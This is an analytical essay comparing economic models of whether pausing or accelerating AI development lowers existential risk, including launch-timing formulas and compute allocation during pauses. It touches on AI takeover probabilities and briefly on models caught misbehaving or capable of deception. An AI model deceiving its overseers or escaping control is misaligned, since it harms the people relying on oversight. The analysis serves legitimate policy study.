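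Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but doubts it for several reasons. He is responding to a 2020 draft by Aschenbrenner alone, in which the hazard rate rises with consumption and falls with the output of a separate safety sector. Thorstad says that most people who worry about existential risk are worried about engineered pathogens and rogue AI, and that these dangers grow more with technology than with consumption.

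He also doubts that a society can always make itself safer by moving workers and researchers into safety work. Full protection from asteroids, for example, would require a way to deflect them. But the same technology could direct an asteroid towards the Earth, and some of the people most concerned about existential risk think developing it would be a mistake.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that these criticisms concern the earlier draft and that they believe the current model is robust to them. They seem right on the first point. The hazard rate now rises with technology unless society gives up a larger share of consumption, so the danger no longer has to come from consumption. The asteroid example still has some force, because it gives a reason to doubt that β is greater than α, and without that condition nobody survives in this model. One counterexample doesn't disprove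 the condition, since β and α describe all dangers taken together, but the condition is an untested empirical assumption.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that societies may not choose the best policy even when it's available. Safety benefits everyone, so each country would rather leave the expense to others, and short election cycles discourage politicians from spending on the distant future. The new model doesn't address this objection, because it assumes that a single planner makes the best choice at every date. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the effect of faster growth could shrink or even reverse if policy is bad enough.

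An estimate in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's appendix suggests that actual policy is far from optimal. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley judged that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over ten years would lower the risk of existential catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85 percent. That is about 0.064 percent of world consumption for a cut of at least 5.4 percent in the hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use these figures to check that β is above 1, and the figures imply a value over 86. With the simulation's β of 2, the same spending would reduce the hazard by only 0.13 percent. If safety is as cheap as the estimate implies, the planner in their model would already have bought much more of it than the world has.

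In the model, greater wealth improves safety only through policy. If governments won't spend more on safety as they get richer, a pause that causes ten years of lost growth doesn't reduce safety much.

### When protection improves with the calendar

Slowing down helps in the example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner described earlier, in which the safety index falls as (1 + t)^(−2) regardless of how technology develops. If technology permanently grows as (1 + t)^0.5 instead of (1 + t)^1.5, the chance of survival rises from zero to 13.5 percent.

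A temporary pause also helps on the slower path. Suppose t counts years, and technology stands still for the first ten, then follows its old path ten years late. The cumulative hazard during the pause is 0.91, which is high because the example starts with a hazard rate of 1 a year. But by the end of the pause, the safety index has fallen to less than one hundredth of its starting value, so the hazard after the pause adds only 0.49. The total is 1.40 instead of 2, and the chance of survival rises from 13.5 percent to 24.7 percent.

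In the main model, all protection comes from advancing technology, while in this example it all comes with time. Between these extremes, a short pause leaves the eventual probability of catastrophe unchanged if protection improves by a fraction w/R each year regardless of technology. With the figures from the simulation, this is 0.001 / 0.43, or about 0.23 percent a year.

### How far the result applies to AI

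An AI pause would be closer to the second extreme than a halt to all technology would be, because most other technology would keep advancing. The argument for speed concerns what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call a "perfectly balanced acceleration", in which everything that affects the hazard rate speeds up together. They don't claim that the argument holds for individual technologies. They say that supporting vaccines while discouraging research that makes pathogens easier to engineer may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research would.

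During an AI pause, vaccines, computer security and regulation could keep improving, so the world would reach the next level of AI with better protection than on the reference path. But protection that depends on progress in frontier AI would stall. Amodei, for example, argued that researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers from the weak models of 2023.

The simulation's risk of 0.1 percent a year covers every catastrophe that humans might cause, including nuclear war. The world faces the danger of nuclear war with or without an AI pause, so a pause prolongs that danger only if more advanced AI would have reduced it. But a pause might directly prolong the danger from AI systems already in use, by delaying their replacement with a better-understood successor.

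Some measures that people would call a pause don't slow technology in the model's sense. For example, a ban on using an existing dangerous AI system reduces x. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, and growth lowers risk in their model partly because it brings severe regulation sooner. In the more general version, concern for the future can even justify controls strict enough to end growth in consumption. A halt to training new AI models is harder to classify, because it gives up some consumption, as a cut in x does, but also delays knowledge.

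The wealth effect may be too slow to matter for AI. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an EA Forum thread about an earlier draft, asked why many of the graphs cover hundreds of years when discussions of AI risk mostly look 20 to 100 years ahead. In the simulation, the hazard rate doesn't start to fall for another 25 years. If very dangerous AI arrives within five years, the world will be about 10 percent richer by then at 2 percent annual growth, which is unlikely to transform its safety policy. AI might make growth much faster, but then the wealth would arrive at the same time as the danger.

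*AI acceleration*, an essay in the newsletter *Faster, please!*, presents the paper as support for the view that "Slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all." This claim goes well beyond the paper's result, which doesn't compare AI with other technologies or rank slow progress against other risks.

According to the 2024 abstract, acceleration typically raises risk only if policy fails badly or the acceleration itself is dangerous. In the abstract of the latest version, from December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner instead describe a risk-minimizing growth rate that "is typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster progress raises consumption and lowers risk. According to passages that 2PM quotes from the new text, the rate can be finite if running experiments faster makes them disproportionately dangerous, but it stays above zero as long as existing technology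 carries any danger.

Slowing AI down could still reduce the risk if it is now advancing faster than the safest rate. A complete stop followed by a return to the old speed would not help unless something else improved during the pause. Without such an improvement, development would have to continue at a lower speed to reduce the risk.

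## Delaying a single risky launch

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, the passage of time does not by itself reduce risk. Binder's 2021 model drops that assumption and simplifies almost everything else. All the danger from superintelligence comes at the moment of launch, when the system either drives humanity extinct, with probability q, or proves to be aligned. An aligned system would protect humanity from every other threat, so a successful launch ends all further risk.

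The world faces the background hazard, b, until the launch. Waiting gives researchers time to lower q, but it also prolongs exposure to b. Binder looks for the launch date that gives humanity the best chance of surviving both the wait and the launch.

### When to stop waiting

If b is constant, the chance of surviving until a launch at time T is e^(−bT), and the chance of surviving the launch itself is 1 − q. The chance of surviving both is

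S = e^(−bT) × (1 − q)

A little more waiting raises 1 − q by however much q falls, but shrinks the whole product at the rate b. Setting the derivative of S to zero shows where the two effects balance. Before that point, waiting pays because

−dq/dt > b × (1 − q)

The left side is how fast the launch risk is falling. On the right, b has less effect when the launch is very dangerous, because a background catastrophe then destroys a future that the launch would probably have destroyed anyway. If q is 50 percent, a background hazard of 1 percent a year reduces the chance of final survival by only half a percentage point for each year of delay.

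Suppose that safety research lowers q exponentially at a rate r, so that q = q₀e^(−rT). (This r is unrelated to the remaining hazard, R.) The launch risk then falls at a speed of rq, and the condition becomes rq > b(1 − q), or

q > b / (r + b)

The best policy is to wait until the launch risk q has fallen to b/(r + b), where r is the annual rate at which q falls and b is the annual background hazard, and then launch. If q starts below that level, waiting only adds risk. With Binder's illustrative values of 10 percent for r and 0.1 percent for b, the best time to launch is when q reaches about 1 percent.

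The condition can give the wrong answer when progress is less regular, because it only compares launching now with launching slightly later. Suppose q stays at 30 percent for ten years while researchers do preparatory work, then drops to 15 percent. The condition favors an immediate launch in each of those ten years. Launching immediately gives a 70 percent chance of survival, while waiting until q drops gives about 84 percent.

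### A worked example

Let q start at 30 percent and fall at 5 percent a year, with a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year. After a five-year delay, q is 0.30 × e^(−0.25), or 23.4 percent. The chance of surviving those five years is e^(−0.005), or 99.5 percent. The total risk is 1 − 0.995 × 0.766, or about 23.7 percent.

| Delay | Launch risk, q | Risk of a background catastrophe first | Total risk | Total risk if research achieves nothing (r = 0) |
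|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 percent | 0 | 30.0 percent | 30.0 percent |
| 5 years | 23.4 percent | 0.5 percent | 23.7 percent | 30.3 percent |
| 20 years | 11.0 percent | 2.0 percent | 12.8 percent | 31.4 percent |
| 55 years | 1.9 percent | 5.4 percent | 7.2 percent | 33.7 percent |
| 100 years | 0.2 percent | 9.5 percent | 9.7 percent | 36.7 percent |
| 357 years | Almost zero | 30.0 percent | 30.0 percent | 51.0 percent |

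Under the stopping condition, the launch should happen when its risk q falls to 0.001 / 0.051, or 2.0 percent, which takes about 55 years. By then, most of the total risk comes from the wait. With these numbers, no amount of safety research could justify waiting more than 357 years.

### Testing a delay of fixed length

A government deciding on a five-year moratorium doesn't need to know whether 55 years would be better. It needs to compare launching on the date when the launch would otherwise happen, at risk q, with launching δ years later, at risk q′. The delay lowers the total risk if

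bδ < ln((1 − q′) / (1 − q))

This is the earlier rule for ΔH, with b as the hazard during the pause, R = −ln(1 − q) and R′ = −ln(1 − q′). Only the launch risks at the two dates matter, so it makes no difference whether progress comes steadily or all in the final month. In the worked example, the five-year delay adds 0.005 to the cumulative hazard and removes 0.091. It would break even if q fell only from 30 percent to 29.65 percent, which requires r to be about 0.24 percent a year.

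A delay can pass this test and still be much too short or too long. In the example, every delay under 357 years passes. Gan extends the comparison to danger spread over time instead of concentrated in one launch.

### How large the background hazard is

Only the part of the background hazard b that a successful launch would remove counts against waiting. If half of b would remain even after a successful launch, only the other half counts, and the best launch risk in the example falls from 2.0 percent to 1.0 percent.

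On the other hand, existing AI systems may themselves be dangerous, and Binder's list of threats that a superintelligence could defend against includes malicious AI. The pause hazard in Gan's scenario is about 2.8 percent a year. If we add that to the background hazard in the worked example, the five-year delay raises the total risk from 30 percent to about 34 percent. (Gan's figure is for an AI that fully automates software engineering, and safety research in that scenario is far more productive than 5 percent a year.)

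McAleese's essay *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* estimates b from Toby Ord's judgments. It divides the dangers other than AI into three groups:

- Natural state risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, add up to about 1 in 10,000 per century.
- State risks from human activity are larger. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage each come to about 1 in 1,000 per century.
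- Step risks from other new technologies, mainly engineered pandemics and dangers nobody has foreseen, add up to about 8 percent per century.

McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that alignment research would take about 50 years to bring this close to zero. These guesses give the one percentage point a year mentioned earlier. All the state risks together add about 0.003 percent a year, around 300 times less. If they were the only other danger, humanity could delay superintelligence by 1,000 years with little accumulated risk.

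The step risks make the essay's conclusion less certain. If superintelligence came first, it might protect humanity from engineered pandemics and other step risks. After a delay, humanity could face those dangers without its help and then face AI as well. McAleese concludes that delay tends to reduce total risk if AI risk is high compared with the sum of the other risks, and that acceleration might reduce it if the other risks are higher or growing. McAleese would prefer to slow down all the risky technologies together, so that waiting for safer AI doesn't expose humanity to the other dangers first.

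The guesses seem to favor delay more strongly than this under Binder's condition. Spread evenly over a century, the step and state risks come to about 0.09 percent a year, close to Binder's 0.1 percent. A fall in q of one percentage point a year easily outweighs that. Waiting 50 years would leave a total risk of about 4.5 percent, against 50 percent for launching immediately. Even if the whole 8 percent risk fell on a single day, launching just before that day would be better than waiting only if q were already below about 8 percent. However, a high AI risk is a reason to delay only if research can lower it.

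### Actors who face more danger than humanity does

Binder points out that a government may care more about its own survival than about humanity's, and so face a higher b. In the worked example, a government at risk of nuclear attack that put its own hazard at 1 percent a year would do best to launch when the launch risk fell to 0.01 / 0.06, or 16.7 percent. That would happen after about 12 years, and humanity's total risk would be 17.6 percent instead of 7.2 percent.

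Binder therefore worries about publishing safety techniques. If q is 20 percent and a new technique cuts it to 15 percent, the government launches immediately, although humanity would be better off waiting. But without the technique, ordinary progress would lower q to 16.7 percent in less than four years, and the government would launch then, at a higher risk. Publication does harm only if something would have prevented that later launch, such as a more patient developer keeping the technique private and launching a safer system first.

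### Counting ordinary deaths

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom also treats superintelligence as a single launch whose risk falls over time, but he maximizes the average remaining lifespan of people now alive, so ordinary deaths before the launch count against waiting.

Write d₀ for the yearly death rate before the launch and d₁ for the rate after a successful one. With Bostrom's life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years, d₀ is 2.5 percent and d₁ about 0.07 percent. If the launch happens at time T, the average remaining lifespan is

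E = (1 − e^(−d₀T)) / d₀ + e^(−d₀T) × (1 − q) / d₁

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero gives a best launch risk of

q = (d₀ − d₁) / (d₀ + r)

Because d₁ is so small, this is nearly Binder's formula with the ordinary death rate in place of the background hazard b. The death rate is 25 times b, which raises the best launch risk in the worked example from 2.0 percent to 32.4 percent. Since q starts at 30 percent, already below that level, launching immediately is best in Bostrom's model.

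| Launch date | Total risk of catastrophe in Binder's model | Average remaining lifespan in Bostrom's model |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 30.0 percent | 980 years |
| After 5 years | 23.7 percent | 952 years |
| After 55 years | 7.2 percent | 377 years |

### Why fast and slow progress both shorten the wait

Faster safety progress affects Bostrom's best delay in opposite directions, because it makes a safer launch worth waiting for but also makes that launch possible sooner. For an initial risk of 50 percent, his formula gives the delays and launch risks below. The last column applies Binder's formula, with b at 0.1 percent a year.

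| Yearly fall in launch risk | Best delay, Bostrom | Risk at that launch | Best delay, Binder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | None | 50 percent | 170 years |
| 10 percent | 9.4 years | 18.6 percent | 38 years |
| 50 percent | 3.9 years | 3.4 percent | 8.4 years |
| 90 percent | 1.7 years | 1.0 percent | 3.1 years |
| 99 percent | 11.9 months | 0.5 percent | 1.7 years |

When safety progress is slow, the deaths during a delay outweigh the reduction in launch risk. If the risk falls by 1 percent of its current value each year, waiting a year lowers a 50 percent risk by half a percentage point, while 2.5 percent of the people who might have benefited die. With no progress, launching immediately gives a longer average life than never launching unless the risk is above 97 percent. When progress is very fast, the risk becomes negligible within a year or two, so there is little reason to wait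 longer. For an initial risk of 50 percent, the optimal delay is longest, at about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by just under 8 percent a year.

A higher initial risk can justify a longer wait even when progress is slow. At 95 percent, falling by 1 percent a year, the formula gives about 31 years. (The paper's table has 14.3 years, which a commenter on the LessWrong version of Bostrom's paper identified as a misprint.)

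Slow safety progress also makes the best delay sensitive to how people value their future years. If the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, an immediate launch is best when all years count equally, but a 29-year wait is best when people discount future years at 3 percent. If life after the launch is also twice as good, an immediate launch is best again. When the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay stays between 6.7 and 11.3 years across the same three cases. Bostrom's more elaborate versions of the model let the pace of safety progress change once the system exists.

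### Lifespan and the risk of catastrophe

An early launch is still riskier in Bostrom's basic model, where the launch risk falls with every year of waiting. The best time to launch is when waiting longer would lose existing people more expected years of life than the added safety would gain them. The risk at that point can be large. If it starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best launch comes after nearly nine years, when the risk is 32 percent. Ordinary deaths don't make human extinction more likely, since new generations replace the people who die. Someone minimizing the eventual risk should therefore weigh the benefit of waiting against b rather than the death rate.

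Bostrom says he had planned a second analysis aimed at minimizing existential risk, but set it aside because the paper was already long. He also notes that his 2003 paper on delayed technology found that very long delays could be best for humanity as a whole if they lowered existential risk.

The main objection is that lifespan is the wrong thing to maximize. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticizes Bostrom for leaving out future generations and for counting people's well-being instead of what they want. Many people care about what happens after their deaths, and Haggstrom doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a requirement Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss.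 A commenter on LessWrong adds that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality.

Replying to similar objections on LessWrong, Bostrom said he would not endorse this way of valuing outcomes as a complete view. He considers it one part of a more plausible view and thinks it useful to work out the implications of each part separately. He also argued that governments in practice come closer to serving their existing citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live. He said that one can analyze the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it.

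That is a reasonable defense of doing the calculation, but it doesn't justify using the calculation alone to choose a launch date. Another commenter on Bostrom's paper tested how much leaving out future generations matters by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for those generations. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the launch moves from eight months away to 11 years away. Average remaining lifespan falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the launch risk from about 19 percent to about 6 percent.

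## When safety research during a pause lowers the total risk

Binder and Bostrom assume that the risk of a launch falls at a given rate while humanity waits. Gan models the safety research that would lower the risk, and treats danger as arising throughout development instead of at a single launch. This research needs compute (chips, data centers and electricity) that the developer could also use to build stronger models or serve customers.

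### Capability, compute and safety knowledge

Gan's capability level F is 0 when AI fully automates software engineering and 1 when it surpasses top human experts. At full speed, the developer uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers. Total compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling the compute for capability research doubles its speed. Stronger models also speed it up, so the same compute produces progress ten times as fast at the end as at the start. F therefore rises slowly for about a year and then quickly, passing 0.5 in month 15 and reaching 1 in month 18.

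Meanwhile, safety research adds to the stock of safety knowledge, Z. The hazard rate is

λ = [u(F) + v(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−Z)

The bracketed term is the sum of state hazard and step hazard, as before, and safety knowledge reduces both by the same proportion. In the basic version, what researchers learn from one model protects every later model equally well.

At full speed, the monthly hazard rate rises from 0.0047 to 1.20 over the 18 months, even with the safety knowledge the developer gains. Half of the starting rate is step hazard, which stops during a pause, and the other half is the pause hazard, w.

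### The exact condition

Suppose development stops for δ months, and researchers gain safety knowledge at a rate of m a month. Their work makes the existing model safer too, so the hazard of waiting falls during the pause. After τ months it is w × e^(−mτ). Adding this up over the whole pause gives an exposure of

w × (1 − e^(−mδ)) / m

Development then repeats its reference path, with the same speed at every capability level, but with mδ more safety knowledge than it would have had. This multiplies the remaining hazard, R, by e^(−mδ), which saves (1 − e^(−mδ)) × R. The change in cumulative hazard is the exposure minus the saving:

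ΔH = −[(1 − e^(−mδ)) / m] × (mR − w)

The fraction in square brackets is the length of the pause in effective months. It is shorter than δ because later months of waiting are safer than the first, and the gap widens as the pause gets longer. The fraction is always positive, so the sign of ΔH depends only on mR − w. A pause lowers the risk exactly when the learning rate times the remaining hazard is greater than the pause hazard.

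In the first month of the pause, research removes a fraction m of all future risk, which lowers the total risk by about mR, while waiting raises it by about w. If m = 0, the pause only adds risk, by wδ, as in a pure shift.

Whether this kind of pause lowers the total risk doesn't depend on its length, because research shrinks w and R in the same proportion. If the first month lowers the risk, every later month does too, although each lowers it by less than the one before. Gan finds that the best length is either zero or the longest that the regulator allows. In the earlier illustration, no pause longer than fifty years could help, but only because the hazard of waiting stayed constant. Here that hazard shrinks, so even an endless pause adds a total of only w/m to the cumulative hazard.

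This requires research to stay as productive in its tenth year as in its first. The formula also leaves out compute growth during a pause, which would let developers move faster afterwards.

### A twelve-month pause in Gan's scenario

At the start of the scenario, R is 1.386 and w is 0.00235 a month. If safety research keeps its usual 5 percent of compute, m is 0.086 a month, so each month of research removes about 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

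The first month of a pause then cuts cumulative hazard by 0.086 × 1.386 = 0.119 and adds 0.002, a net reduction of 0.117. A twelve-month pause counts as 7.48 effective months, so it reduces cumulative hazard by 7.48 × 0.117, or about 0.875, from 1.386 to 0.511. This lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent.

Gan fitted the model to the AI Futures Project's judgments of 75 and 40 percent, so the 40 percent is an input rather than a result. A target of 60 percent would have given an m of 0.037 in the same equation. When *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* starts from a full-speed risk of 25 percent instead of 75, it lowers the target from 40 to 10 percent to keep the same proportional cut in cumulative hazard.

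Changing m affects the size of the effect much more than its sign. The pause would break even at m = w/R, or about 0.0017 a month, about one fiftieth of the fitted value. Over a year, that corresponds to the 2 percent break-even cut calculated earlier.

### What the AI Futures Project claimed

The two percentages come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for US regulation that the AI Futures Project put together in most of a week and published in August 2026. The group says it is highly uncertain about how fast AI will improve and how hard alignment will be, and it gives the numbers only "for the sake of example".

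In the example, third-party assessors estimate a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover if development proceeds at full speed. They think a "safety case regime", the government cap on each company's risk mentioned earlier, applied month by month, could reduce this to around 40 percent while the US stayed ahead of China.

That is different from a year in which development stops and safety research carries on as usual. To stay under the limit, a company might withdraw a model it caught misbehaving, switch to safer but less efficient algorithms, or pay for closer monitoring of the models it uses internally. These measures would account for some of the fall from 75 to 40 percent. In the calibration, Gan attributes all of it to a year of ordinary safety research, which would make m too high.

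The AI Futures Project also thinks extra time is much more useful late in the process, when smarter AIs can help with alignment. But the pause Gan uses to fit m comes at the very beginning, when a month of research should achieve the least.

The value of m could also be too low. The project doesn't specify how much delay the regime would cause, and estimates only that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. If the regime reached 40 percent with six months of delay, each month would have achieved more than Gan assumes. The first two reasons seem stronger than this one, but nobody can correct the number without knowing how the 40 percent divides among the measures.

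By December, the group had also become less enthusiastic about the regime. In explaining a disagreement with Amodei, Lifland refers readers to a newer post in which the group argues that pacing development by safety cases is not the right approach for now.

### Where the freed compute goes

A pause frees the compute that capability research was using, which is half of the total. In one of the two versions described earlier, the developer moves that half into safety research. In the other, the developer gives all compute to customers, including the 5 percent that safety research had before.

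Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated compute, because a company also learns from studying the models it has already deployed. The other half grows with the square root of safety research's share of compute:

m = 0.086 × [½ + ½ × √(safety share / 5 percent)]

Moving the freed compute into safety research raises safety's share of compute from 5 to 55 percent, an elevenfold increase. Half of the usual learning speed comes from safety compute and grows with its square root, so that half becomes 3.32 times as large and learning overall becomes 2.16 times as fast. If all of this compute goes to customers instead, including the original 5 percent, learning falls to half its usual speed.

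| Use of compute during a twelve-month pause | Learning, compared with usual | Cumulative hazard | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | – | 1.386 | 75 percent |
| All compute to customers | 0.5 | 0.849 | 57 percent |
| Safety research keeps its usual 5 percent | 1 | 0.511 | 40 percent |
| Freed compute to safety research | 2.16 | 0.160 | 15 percent |
| All compute to safety research | 2.74 | 0.091 | 9 percent |

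The result for the customer-only pause depends heavily on the first half of the formula. If companies learned nothing about safety from their deployed models, that pause would raise the risk to 75.7 percent instead of lowering it to 57 percent. The one-half and the square root are illustrative assumptions, as is m.

More safety research doesn't require a pause. The extra compute can come from customers or from capability research. Gan examines this choice in a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). If the compute comes from customers, capability can keep advancing at its usual speed. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the risk falls from 75 to 53.6 percent if every lab must use 25 percent of its compute for safety, even though the labs still race. That is a slightly better result than a year-long pause in which all compute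 serves customers, though the set-ups differ.

The AI Futures Project proposes a customer-only pause as a stopgap, mainly because it would be easy to enforce. Auditors would only have to check that all compute was serving outside customers. Companies might still generate training data for use after the pause, and human researchers would keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently. The project would like to allow safety research during the pause, but expects regulators to struggle to distinguish it from capability research.

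Its proposed solution is to make companies publish the code and results of their safety work. A company that secretly used this compute to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors. But companies might then keep their best models and algorithms out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, making the research less relevant to the systems that matter.

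The developer's staff also matter, although the formula has no separate term for them. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause in which one company stops capability research and moves its people to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. The value of m depends partly on whether capability researchers would make good safety researchers within a few months.

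### What would make research less productive

Some safety research may need stronger models than researchers have. Amodei compares trying to solve alignment using the models of 2023 to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Those models couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception, so there was little dangerous behavior to study.

On this view, m was close to zero in 2023. But w was presumably also close to zero, so a pause then would have been nearly useless rather than harmful. The same problem could return if the most dangerous failures appear only in systems much stronger than today's, because current models may then be about as informative as those of 2023 were. Bostrom thinks that, for many settings of his model, the best strategy is to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before full deployment.

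Safety knowledge might also not carry over to later systems. Gan tests a version of the model in which half of this knowledge fades as capability rises from 0 to 1. In that version, a year-long pause that moves the freed compute to safety research leaves a risk of about 31 percent instead of 15 percent. Much of the benefit disappears because most of the danger comes near the top of the capability range, where most of the fading has happened. Still, at least half of the knowledge survives at every level, so the break-even learning rate at most doubles, to about 0.0034 a month.

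Knowledge from the pause would protect less if it became obsolete suddenly rather than gradually. If developers switched to a new kind of model that existing alignment methods didn't work on, that knowledge would protect only the systems built before the switch. R in the pause condition would then have to exclude all hazard after the switch.

A third difficulty is that safety research can also make models more capable. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of safety and capability work. When it models a rule that reserves 25 percent of compute for safety research, it assumes that this research advances capability as much as adding 5 percent of compute to capability research would.

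Gan's pause formula leaves out this spillover, which could be large. At the same one-to-five ratio, putting 55 percent of compute into safety research during a pause would advance capability by the same amount as putting 11 percent into capability research. Speed in the model depends on the square root of compute, so development would continue at √(11/50), or about 47 percent, of its usual speed. Step hazard would therefore continue throughout the pause.

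A stricter definition of capability research would prevent this, but it would also rule out some useful safety work. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) count any compute that improves capability as capability compute, even if the work also improves safety. They propose capping this category at 15 percent, which would allow some mixed research, while a complete pause under the same definition would ban all of it. If the most productive alignment research is mixed, m would be lower during a strict pause than during ordinary development.

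### Disagreement about what a year would achieve

Amodei argues for a high m, and so for the value of an extra year or two, because current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. In the November essay, he adds that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz calls it the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment", the view that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

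Lifland doesn't believe that researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even taking into account the companies' plans to use AI in safety research. He calls those plans nebulous.

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, thinks that having AIs do most of the alignment research would help a great deal, because human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, but that the amount of time the AIs had would still matter. In the pause condition, faster research raises m, so each month of waiting achieves more. But it also lowers R, because researchers would learn faster during ordinary development too. If safety research could keep up with capability at full speed, a pause would remove little danger.

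Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, also says that arguments about restraint sometimes don't address the basic case for it directly enough. If opponents accept that humanity might need much more time to survive, refusing to take it amounts to planning to die in the cases where that time is needed. This is a strong argument for being able to pause, but it doesn't establish that any particular pause would be productive. Carlsmith expects an international halt to be harder to design if it also has to let alignment research continue and include a way to decide when development may resume.

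Larsen and Dean estimate that their 15 percent cap, starting in January 2027, would delay the rapid self-improvement of AI by about a year. They consider this "most likely insufficient to prevent AI takeover", and would use the year to set up a more lasting policy. The benefit of that policy would come from slower development after the delay, not from what researchers learned during it, so it isn't part of m.

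In Gan's scenario, "most likely insufficient" roughly translates to a risk above 50 percent after a twelve-month pause, which implies an m below about 0.06 a month. That limit is lower than the fitted 0.086 but still about 35 times the break-even value. Larsen and Dean's pessimism about a single year is therefore compatible with the year lowering the risk considerably.

The scenario also suggests why "a year or two" and "many years" may be closer than they sound. According to the formula, lowering the risk from 75 to 5 percent takes a pause of about 47 months if safety research keeps its usual share of compute, and about 19 months if the freed compute goes to safety research. The learning rates differ by a factor of only 2.16, and informed people could easily disagree by more than that. Both figures assume that research never has diminishing returns over time, so the real pauses would probably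 have to be longer.

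## How the timing of a pause changes its effect

Gan's twelve-month pause came at the start of the takeoff, the 18 months of development that the scenario covers. A regulator who can impose only one year of delay could instead save it for later, when the models are more dangerous but perhaps more useful to safety researchers.

### Why an early month is worth more

As before, a month of pause lowers the cumulative hazard by about mR − w, where m is the learning rate, R is the remaining hazard, and w is the pause hazard. The reduction is larger if the pause comes early in the takeoff. The model in use is weaker then, so w is lower, and more of the danger lies ahead, so R is higher and new knowledge can reduce more of the hazard.

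The table applies Gan's formulas to different starting dates for the pause. Safety research keeps its usual 5 percent of compute, and development follows its old path after the pause. Without a pause, the risk is 75 percent.

| Pause begins | Remaining hazard, R | Pause hazard, w, per month | Hazard removed by the first month | Risk after a twelve-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 1.39 | 0.002 | 0.117 | 40 percent |
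| Month 6 | 1.34 | 0.005 | 0.111 | 43 percent |
| Month 12 | 1.23 | 0.018 | 0.088 | 52 percent |
| Month 15 | 1.05 | 0.051 | 0.039 | 67 percent |
| Month 17 | 0.66 | 0.183 | −0.126 | 90 percent |

Delaying the pause by six months barely reduces its benefit at first, because capability rises slowly early on. Near the end, a delay of a few months can turn a useful pause into a harmful one. Gan finds that the value of an extra month of pause turns negative at month 15.9. About two thirds of the danger still lies ahead at that point, but holding capability constant is more than 30 times as dangerous as it was at the start.

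The value stays positive until month 16.7 if the compute freed by the pause goes to safety research, and until month 14.8 if all compute serves customers. Researchers learn more than four times as fast in the first case, but the cutoff is less than two months later because the pause hazard rises so steeply.

### When waiting can pay

Two other factors favor a late pause. Stronger models may make safety research more productive, and what researchers learn late has less time to become outdated before the most dangerous models arrive.

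Gan tests both. In one variation, the productivity of safety research triples over the takeoff. In another, half of the knowledge gained at the start fades by the end, but none fades during a pause because it fades only as capability advances. Each row below shows a twelve-month pause with the freed compute going to safety research. The risk without a pause is 75 percent in every row.

| Productivity of safety research | Knowledge that lasts the whole takeoff | Best starting date | Fall in risk, starting at month 0 | Fall in risk, starting at the best date |
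|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | All | Month 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Triples | All | Month 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Constant | Half | Month 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Triples | Half | Month 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Tripling research productivity does not by itself change the best date for a pause, because most of the increase comes too late. By month 9.2, capability has risen through only 18 percent of its range, and research is about 22 percent more productive than at the start. If knowledge also fades, the two effects multiply, so a pause at month 9.2 leaves every later model with about 39 percent more usable knowledge than a pause at month 0 would. Only about 6 percent of the danger has passed by then.

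Even in that case, choosing the best date adds only about three percentage points to the benefit of pausing immediately. Waiting helps more when the takeoff is slower. If the takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, the best date in the last row moves to month 26.1, and waiting until then adds about six points. When all the knowledge lasts, month 0 remains the best date, whether or not productivity triples.

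A limit on the monthly hazard can rule out some of these starting dates. In the last row's case, a cap of 0.15 a month allows the pause to start only between months 13.5 and 15.8. After an earlier pause, too little knowledge would remain to keep the final models under the cap, and a later pause would start after the hazard had already exceeded it. The best permitted date is month 13.5, when the pause lowers the risk by 43.2 points. No starting date for this kind of pause meets the scenario's own cap of 0.0492.

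### Why the best length is all or nothing

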